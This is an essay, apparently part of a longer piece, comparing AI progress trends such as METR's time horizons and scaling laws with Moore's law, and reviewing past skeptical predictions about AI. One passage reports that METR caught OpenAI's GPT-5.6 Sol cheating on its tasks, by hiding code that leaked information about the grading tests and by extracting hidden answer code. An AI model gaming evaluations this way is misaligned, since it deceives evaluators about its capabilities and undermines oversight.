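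Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The researchers' machines must become a million times as powerful, which takes about 20 doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. If the same money instead pays for ten researchers with machines a hundred times as powerful, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec did not think ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if computing power grew overnight, but held that "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI". His argument depends on this premise, which, in the weaker form he defended, allows that AI also needs people and time.

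Moravec's causal argument and the analogy depend on different evidence. The analogy relies on the record of wrong predictions that Moore's law would end, but Moravec's argument would be just as strong if nobody had ever made such predictions. If chips had stopped improving altogether in 2020, Moravec would have had to expect slower progress in AI, even though the earlier predictions would still have been wrong.

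### If chips stall, does AI stall?

Skeptics can therefore accept Moravec's view that processing power drives AI and use it to argue that progress will slow. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that "the growth of processing power is what enabled the growth of AI" and that Moore's law is reaching its limits, so AI's growth will soon flatten. It mainly argues against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively, and adds that data and better algorithms will run short too. In 2020, Mind Matters had already linked the slowdown in chips to a possible "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapse.

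1. AI improves because developers get more computing power.
2. They get more computing power only because chips improve.
3. Chips are ceasing to improve.

Therefore, AI will stall.

This needs more than Moravec's premise, because computing power might come from another source. The argument therefore also depends on the second premise, which rules that out.

Figures in Asterisk make it possible to test that premise. By one industry estimate, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute used to train the most advanced models rose about 100 million-fold. Graphics chips, which most developers use to train AI, doubled in speed roughly every two years, or about 45-fold over the same period. That leaves a factor of about two million to explain. Specialized circuits and less precise arithmetic made AI chips faster than the general trend implies, but even if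 they added another factor of ten, a factor of about 200,000 would remain. Developers got most of that by using more chips and training for longer.

The same 2023 article describes more specifically how hardware might stop AI progress. Moving data to and from memory took about 40 percent of large models' training time. Over twenty years, processors had become 90,000 times as fast, but memory could deliver data only 30 times as fast. If that trend continued, and developers did not let these transfers take more than twice as long, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. The article says this world "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040," but treats it as the gloomiest of several possibilities.

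OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The date alone proves little, because a model's name does not fix the amount of compute behind it, but models kept improving. According to AI Digest, in 2022 they could do coding tasks that take a person 30 seconds, and by March 2026 they could do tasks that take over fourteen hours. Chip density hardly increased in that period. Some of the ways around the memory problem were already known in 2023. Manufacturers could stack memory in layers to deliver data faster, though this cost about $120 a gigabyte, compared with $3 for ordinary memory. Researchers had also developed FlashAttention, a method that accesses memory less often and had tripled the training speed of one older model.

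Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computing AI needs. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given result in image recognition halved every 16 months, which is faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Its author later became less confident that such gains would continue. Still, a skeptic who expects AI to stall has to explain why both algorithms and chips will stop improving.

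The reversed argument has failed so far, because higher spending and better methods made up for slower improvement in chips. A version of it could still succeed if spending stops growing, since developers cannot keep multiplying the number of chips they buy forever. The same evidence counts against using Moore's law to support Moravec's conclusion. Computing power may well drive AI, as he thought, but cheaper transistors supplied only a small part of the increase in computing power after 2012.

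## Which AI trends are compared with Moore's law, and how steady are they?

Training compute has grown much faster than the number of components on a chip, but unevenly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 OpenAI analysis which found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, it would have grown nearly 500 billion-fold by 2023, but Asterisk reported an increase of about 100 million-fold for the most advanced models, or one doubling every five months. Differences in which models analysts count could hardly explain a 5,000-fold gap, so growth almost certainly slowed after 2018. Even so, doubling every five months is nearly five times as fast as Moore's two-year rate.

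The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen faster still, and just as unevenly. It halved roughly every two and a half months in Altman's example, compared with every 3.6 months under his rule of a tenfold fall each year. Spending on AI has not fallen with prices, because people use more of it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents (AI models that write and run programs with little supervision) at more than $600 a day, at the prices outside customers pay. A November OpenAI post with the same main title gave a figure of $2,400 a day for October.

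### Scaling laws

People often mention scaling laws alongside these trends, but a scaling law contains no dates. In its simplest form it is

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's error, usually at predicting the next piece of text, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers measure by training models of different sizes. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the error falls by 11 percent. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times as much compute, which is about a million times.

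To turn this into a trend over time, a forecaster has to assume how fast compute grows. If it doubles every five months, those 20 doublings take 100 months, a little over eight years. If developers stop increasing compute, the error stops falling, even though the scaling law still holds.

Models can also improve faster without any change in the growth of compute. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated Anthropic and found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A lower error also doesn't show which tasks a model has learned to do, so researchers need a measure of what models can do. The one that people most often compare with Moore's law is METR's time horizon.

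### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are poor at showing long-term trends because they saturate quickly. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a speech recognition test. Someone looking at its scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. When models master one test, researchers write a harder one, and the new scores are not comparable with the old. METR avoided this problem by rating every task on a single scale, the time a human expert needs to do it.

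Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for AI models, mostly in programming. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script (a small program of typed commands), takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times. For two successful attempts of 30 minutes and two hours, that is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 75. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so its researchers estimated them. Each model tried each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

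Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

Suppose a model succeeds on 94 percent of four-minute tasks, 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. A curve with β equal to 1 and h equal to 60 minutes fits all three. For the 15-minute tasks, for example, it gives 1/(1 + 15/60) = 0.8. The model's time horizon is therefore one hour, even if the test contained no one-hour tasks. If the next model has a two-hour horizon and the same β, its success rate on four-hour tasks rises from 20 to 33 percent, a smaller improvement than "twice the time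 horizon" suggests.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also differs among tasks of the same length. When GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and succeeded on some attempts but not others for the rest.

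### Three doubling times

In the original study, the time horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3 model, released in 2025. A trend line fitted to all the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR published new estimates from 228 tasks. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and had more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was now 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks, though most of the models were the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range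 of difficulty, and admits that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

METR published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, with another new set of tasks, some of them far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

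| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The three doubling times people usually quote, seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months, come from different sets of tasks and different periods, so the decline between them does not by itself show a steady acceleration. Some acceleration is likely, since models released after 2023 lie on a steeper line than the whole series whichever tasks METR uses. But in January METR had already measured 89 days for models released since 2024, so the November figure is not clear evidence that progress sped up during 2026.

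The time horizon METR reports for a given model can change by half when METR replaces some of the tasks. Moore's law had a similar problem, because Moore switched from the chips with the lowest cost per component to the most complex chips between his two forecasts. That changed which chips he tracked, but not the number of components on any given chip.

An exponential curve fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date). METR did not adopt an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. It also pointed out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The data therefore cannot rule out a ceiling, even though they are a poor basis for estimating one.

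### Not enough long tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in February METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the best model two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

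METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

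The highest of these estimates is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the choice of how to score the cheating changed the result by the equivalent of about 20 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgment was sensible, but METR was using the trend to interpret a measurement that should have tested the trend.

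The longer tasks in the November update extend the range of task lengths that can be measured, but few of the longest tasks have measured human times. In January METR had them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the newest set are estimates too. Evaluators are reluctant to pay several engineers to spend a week each on a task that may turn out to be broken.

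### Success half the time

Gary Marcus has been the most persistent critic of the 50 percent threshold. After the Mythos result, some commentators worried that the model had "broken" the chart by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that this was true only because the bar was so low, and that there was plenty of room left at 80 or 95 percent. He thinks the main problem with generative AI has always been reliability, which a 50 percent success rate does not address.

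METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon and doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) similarly takes the 80 percent length to be about a quarter of the 50 percent length. If that ratio stayed fixed, the 80 percent horizon would grow at the same rate as the 50 percent horizon and reach any given length only two doubling periods later.

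The ratio is not fixed, though. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent, nearly eleven times its 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, which was about the same as for older models. The agreement between the two trends is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR calculates both numbers from the same two-parameter curve. Better results on very long tasks can even lower the 80 percent horizon, because the curve bends to fit them, as one of the original study's main authors explained in a list of the measure's limitations (METR, 2026).

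METR has no numbers for 99 percent reliability. To measure it, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with mistakes in far fewer than one in a hundred. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99 percent at any length. METR expects the trend at high reliability to look like the others, but this is a guess, and Marcus is right that nobody has measured it.

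The people whose times define the scale were not very reliable either. In the original study, they succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51 percent. METR says that many of the failures had nothing to do with the difficulty of the task, so this is not a fair measure of what professionals can do.

### Clean tasks

Unlike much real work, most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists the differences that METR had acknowledged: the tasks involve no other people or agents, few limit resources or punish a single mistake, and their surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them. METR had scored the tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30 percent of the time, and Witkin argues that METR should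 have made this its main result.

METR found that messiness lowers AI agents' success rate but does not seem to slow their improvement. In its original study, performance rose at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. The rate of improvement matters more for the comparison with Moore's law than the success rate in any one year. But a computer could grade even METR's messier tasks, so the finding may not extend to work that only a person can judge. In later research, METR found that agents did much worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

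The November update includes some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated the best recent evaluation designs, by models such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to calculate a doubling time.

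The choice of subject matters at least as much. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics and programming, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The exponential trends in the different fields are similar, so a 100-fold gap, or 6.6 doublings, would put computer use two or three years behind.

Marcus and Davis go further and call the vertical axis of the chart arbitrary. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage, for example, depends on the passage's length and on whether the script is familiar. They argue that on one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks, GPT-4 could succeed half the time at tasks that take people 30 seconds, and that on another set the figure could be 20 minutes. METR largely concedes this, saying that a time horizon is always relative to a field, a set of tasks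 and a group of people. It also reports a case in which the whole approach seemed to fail. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price was unrelated to how often a model succeeded at it, although more expensive jobs presumably take people longer. The METR researcher who reported this still does not know why.

METR defends its results by saying that it cares about the slope. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. But the slope also depends on the tasks. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, it got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on its own tasks. METR suspects the difference arose because the estimated human times for the easiest SWE-bench Verified problems were too short.

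Developers may also be training models for exactly this kind of test. They can use any task that a computer can grade for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success. METR therefore has to invent gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which one of its researchers describes as hard. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which compares the chart with Moore's law, says the companies compete for the longest time horizon and spend hundreds of billions of dollars partly in the hope of keeping the line going up. Chipmakers also worked to keep Moore's law going, but they could do so only by putting more transistors on a chip, whereas an AI company can raise its time horizon by making its models better at METR's kind of task in particular.

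### The human timings

Witkin's most serious complaint is that the people METR timed on its tasks were too small and unusual a group to represent software engineers in general. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and had about three successful attempts per task. It also paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

Hourly pay gave people less reason to work slowly than it might seem, because METR also offered a bonus to the fastest person on each task. The bonus equalled the hourly rate times the average time that everyone took. At $80 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, working an extra hour would earn $80 but could lose someone the $320 bonus. This removed most of the incentive to work slowly for people who expected to win, but it gave others no reason to hurry.

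The small number of people timed affects the level of the trend more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every time horizon by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because someone giving up after five hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

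An error that grows with task length could still distort the slope. Tasks in METR's original study spanned a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the true range would be 12.3 doublings, and the doubling time would be only 8 percent longer. The same error would have a larger effect on the trend since 2023. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, or 6.5 doublings, and removing one doubling would lengthen the doubling time by 18 percent. METR has few human times for its longest tasks, so such an error would affect the recent acceleration most. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a related problem, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers.

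Witkin also found that about a third of the groups of tasks he could identify had solutions on the internet, which models might have memorized. To check how well its results carried over, METR tried agents on a small set of problems from its own private code, which no model could have seen. When METR rated the problems by how long outside contractors took, the agents did about as well as their time horizons predicted, so memorization probably does not explain much of the trend. But the people who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors, and by their times the agents did worse than predicted. A "two-hour task" on METR's scale is one that takes someone new to the project two hours, and an experienced colleague might finish it in 20 minutes or less.

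### Work inside AI companies

In late 2026, AI companies began to publish data on how often agents succeed at the tasks their own researchers give them. Ramez Naam used these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He calculated that agents reached 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam found that the gap was growing, because the length of tasks on which OpenAI's agents reached 80 percent success had increased much more slowly since June than METR's trend implied.

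OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If each range is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's curve can be drawn through the two points for each month.

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% length | Implied 80% length |
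|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80 percent success, 16 minutes, matches Naam's. Some of that is luck, because 16 minutes is far from the task lengths that OpenAI reported on. If success on the longer tasks had been 33 percent instead of 35, the same calculation would give 24 minutes. But the numbers support his claim that agents in real research reach 80 percent only on tasks that take minutes, and that this length has grown slowly.

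His conclusion also depends on the threshold. The 50 percent length grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the seven months METR first reported. Agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks but only a little more reliable at short ones. Some short requests may fail for reasons a better model cannot fix, such as a researcher's unclear instructions, and these failures would especially limit the 80 percent length.

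Part of the 33-fold gap probably comes from differences in how the human times were estimated. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the company's code, they should be shorter than METR's for the same work, and METR's own experiment suggests they would be 5 to 18 times shorter. That would leave a gap of about two- to sevenfold. Naam also allows for this difference, but puts it at no more than tenfold. The remaining gap is still large and in the direction Witkin and Marcus would expect.

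A single task length also hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents at OpenAI succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In the same post, the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true if most tasks researchers give the agents are not well defined.

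### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is evidence that AI is improving quickly on real work as well as on tests, although a reader might infer from Naam's figures that progress on real work is slow. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*. It gives AI agents freelance projects that people had done for pay, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. These projects were not written to suit an automatic grader, so the index avoids several of the objections to METR's tasks. At first, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

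Marcus had used the same index in May to argue for calm. He guessed that Mythos would score under 20 percent, perhaps under 10, and expected the number of jobs that AI could take over entirely to stay small. His guess was about an earlier model, so the November result does not show that it was wrong. But the best score had risen to more than twice his upper limit by then, so a low score can stop being reassuring within six months.

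The index is a poor candidate for a new Moore's law, however. Its score can double only once more, to 83 percent. METR chose to measure task length partly to avoid such a ceiling, though it still has to find tasks that are long enough. Scores on the index also vary considerably between models released at about the same time. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21 percent, half the score of Fable 5.2, so an analyst who had tested only those two would have drawn a much flatter line.

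## What was AI said to be unable to do, and what happened?

Trend lines like METR's are recent, and for most of AI's history skeptics argued about particular achievements, such as winning at chess or driving a car. People who expect fast progress now collect those claims as evidence that skeptics are usually wrong. To check a claim, we need its original wording, its deadline if it had one, and the skeptic's reason for making it. Some of the best-known claims proved false. In other cases, a machine reached the milestone by a method the skeptic had not criticized, so part of the skeptic's reasoning may still be right. Some claims are too vague to check.

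### Chess

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, was mostly about the programs of the time, one of which had lost at chess to a ten-year-old beginner. People often remember Dreyfus as having said that computers would never play good chess, and AI researchers were delighted when he lost to a program from MIT in 1967. He replied that he had only described the state of the art, which is a fair reading of what he wrote.

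Dreyfus's reason was that good players see which part of the board matters without going through the alternatives, while a program has to count out moves one by one. A program that looks d turns ahead, with b possible moves per turn, faces b^d final positions. With 30 moves per turn and 12 turns, that is 30^12, or about 5 × 10^17. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could check about 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed 84 years to check all of those positions.

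Chess programs avoid most of this work. Once a program finds one reply that ruins a move, it can drop the move without examining the other replies. If it looks at the best moves first, it has to check only about 2 × b^(d/2) positions, which here is 1.5 billion. Deep Blue could check that many in about seven seconds. Real programs don't order moves perfectly, but they come close enough for counting to be practical. So if Dreyfus meant that counting out moves could not lead to masterly chess, he was wrong, because Deep Blue won with that method.

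The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a clearer prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought that any program able to do so would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. He gave no deadline. Deep Blue refuted the prediction, since it could do nothing except play chess.

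Hofstadter had changed his mind by then. In February 1996, Deep Blue won a single game in an earlier match, which Kasparov went on to win. Hofstadter told The New York Times after that game, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

Critics of AI skeptics call this moving the goalposts. The charge is only partly fair, because Hofstadter openly admitted his mistake and drew a reasonable conclusion from it. Deep Blue did show that a machine can play superb chess without general intelligence. But no evidence could change the mind of a skeptic who reasoned this way after every success, since each task a machine mastered would turn out not to have required thought. Hofstadter did not keep reasoning this way. In a 2023 interview quoted by the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, he said he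 had once expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years. Progress in translation, answering questions and writing poetry had caught him "completely" off guard and frightened him.

### Go

In July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat, The New York Times published an article by George Johnson about the board game Go. It quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go." He added that it might take even longer. At the time, a bright beginner with a few months of practice could beat the best programs.

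The reasoning was good. A Go player has around 250 possible moves per turn. Even if a program always examined the best moves first, looking 12 turns ahead would mean checking about 5 × 10^14 positions, which would take a machine as fast as Deep Blue four weeks per move. Judging which side was ahead in the resulting positions would also be hard, because Go has no simple equivalent of counting the pieces in chess.

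DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016, less than 19 years after the article. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. The estimate of a hundred years was far too long, even allowing for Hut's "may". But the skeptics were right that brute-force search would not be enough, and the way AlphaGo picked out good moves is closer to what Dreyfus thought human players do.

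Johnson also wrote that a computer victory at Go would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing, but AlphaGo could only play Go. Johnson had repeated Hofstadter's mistake just after watching Deep Blue win. Skeptics who treat a task as a test of general intelligence tend both to predict too late a date for its completion and to expect too much of the machine that first does it.

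### Driving and moving tables

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), a book about which jobs computers would leave to people, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers do well at work that programmers can describe in rules. Their example of work that programmers can't describe this way was a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic. They wrote that the driver takes in so much at once that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce the behavior.

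Google revealed in 2010 that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads, with a person ready to take over. The project became Waymo, which has offered rides to the public in Phoenix without anyone at the wheel since 2020. Engineers trained neural networks on large amounts of recorded driving to recognize other road users and predict what they would do, instead of writing down everything a driver knows. This is the clearest case of a milestone reached by another method. Levy and Murnane were wrong to think that driving was safe from computers, but they were mostly right about rules. Their claim had no deadline, and driverless cars arrived years later than many of the companies building them had promised.

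In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a claim on Lex Fridman's podcast that was much easier to test. Anyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000".

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could answer the question correctly within about a year. LeCun had said "never", so one correct answer is enough to refute him. OpenAI had trained the model on text and computer code, nearly all from before the podcast, so it had not simply memorized a discussion of his example. Even if no text explains what happens to an object on a moving table, many texts depend on the fact, such as stories in which someone carries a tray of glasses, and a model can learn a regularity that no writer states.

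He was illustrating a broader view, that models which learn only from text will have a poor grasp of the physical world. That view is much harder to score because it includes no standard for a good grasp. Developers now also train leading models on images, so a current model's success would not settle what models can learn from text alone.

### Economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet on his claim, and Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, took the other side for $500. In January 2023, Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D, as Barnett recalls in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued from base rates, since he thought at least 95 percent of new technologies promise far too much and then disappoint.

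Under the terms of the bet, Caplan will give an AI of Barnett's choice his six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029, and grade them as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five. As of an earlier count, Caplan had won all twenty of his bets that had come due, according to Econlib.

OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three months later. It scored 73 on the same midterm, well above the 60 needed for an A, and would have placed fourth in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, according to *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He first suspected that his own blog post about the exam was in the training data. To check, he gave GPT-4 a newer exam from a different course in April. It scored 74 out of 90, and an A started at 50, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

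"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote. He did not concede, because inflation was shrinking what he would owe and he still saw a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. In early 2025, traders on a prediction market put his chances at 7 percent, according to the page for a related question, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The bet is formally open, but the expectation behind it was wrong by about six years.

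A reader pointed out the weakness in Caplan's reasoning before GPT-4 appeared. By Caplan's figure, someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right 95 percent of the time, but will miss every technology that matters. The base rate gives the odds when nothing else is known about a technology, and Caplan's friends had evidence about this one.

Still, whether AI could pass a college economics exam in April 2023 depended on the exam. Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his recent finals, and wrote that his students could stop worrying. Caplan's exam partly tested whether students had done the reading, and GPT-4 got full marks for correctly stating what two authors, including Landsburg, had argued. On the same exam, it lost most of the points on a question about licensing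 car mechanics, which required basic reasoning about supply and demand.

### Research mathematics

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, changed his mind almost as fast. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that by 2030 no AI would be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few published in 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying that he gave three-to-one odds. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so he would break even if AI had a 25 percent chance of succeeding, and he presumably thought the chance was lower.

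By February 2026, Litt expected to lose the bet, and he conceded in August, more than three years early. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that OpenAI had just announced new results on ten open problems. No AI had yet written a paper that met the bet's terms, but Litt expected one very soon.

He also explained what he had got wrong. In 2025 the models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any person but did little good research, so he inferred that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected. The models still lack others, but Litt told Be Giant that their strengths elsewhere are great enough to make up for this. His bet is thus partly a case of AI succeeding by another method. He had also assumed that a model able to write one top paper could write any top paper, and in August he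 said this was definitely not true.

In July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Sixteen months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Litt's remark looks worse now than it was, because he denied only that such a proof was *clearly* coming, and in July 2025 it was not. In the same comment he said that the obstacles might be overcome soon, or might have been overcome already.

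Someone collecting failed predictions would quote only the two words. Litt makes a related criticism of himself. He says his comments in that period were mostly cautious in content, but their mood showed how badly he had misjudged the models.

Barnett and Besiroglu, who won these bets, had earlier bet together that AI would take longer to reach a set of milestones. Both paid before the deadline, and one of them explained on the market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that their expected timelines had been "simply too long".

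### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. The essay was widely mocked, including by Sam Altman. If the title meant that AI based on neural networks was about to stop improving, it was proved wrong within months.

Marcus says the essay made a narrower claim. In the passage he regards as central, part of which he reprinted in Fortune (2025), he wrote that there were "serious holes in the scaling argument", the first being that the measures which had improved with scale did not capture what mattered. He also wrote that scaling laws, like Moore's law, were observations that might not hold forever.

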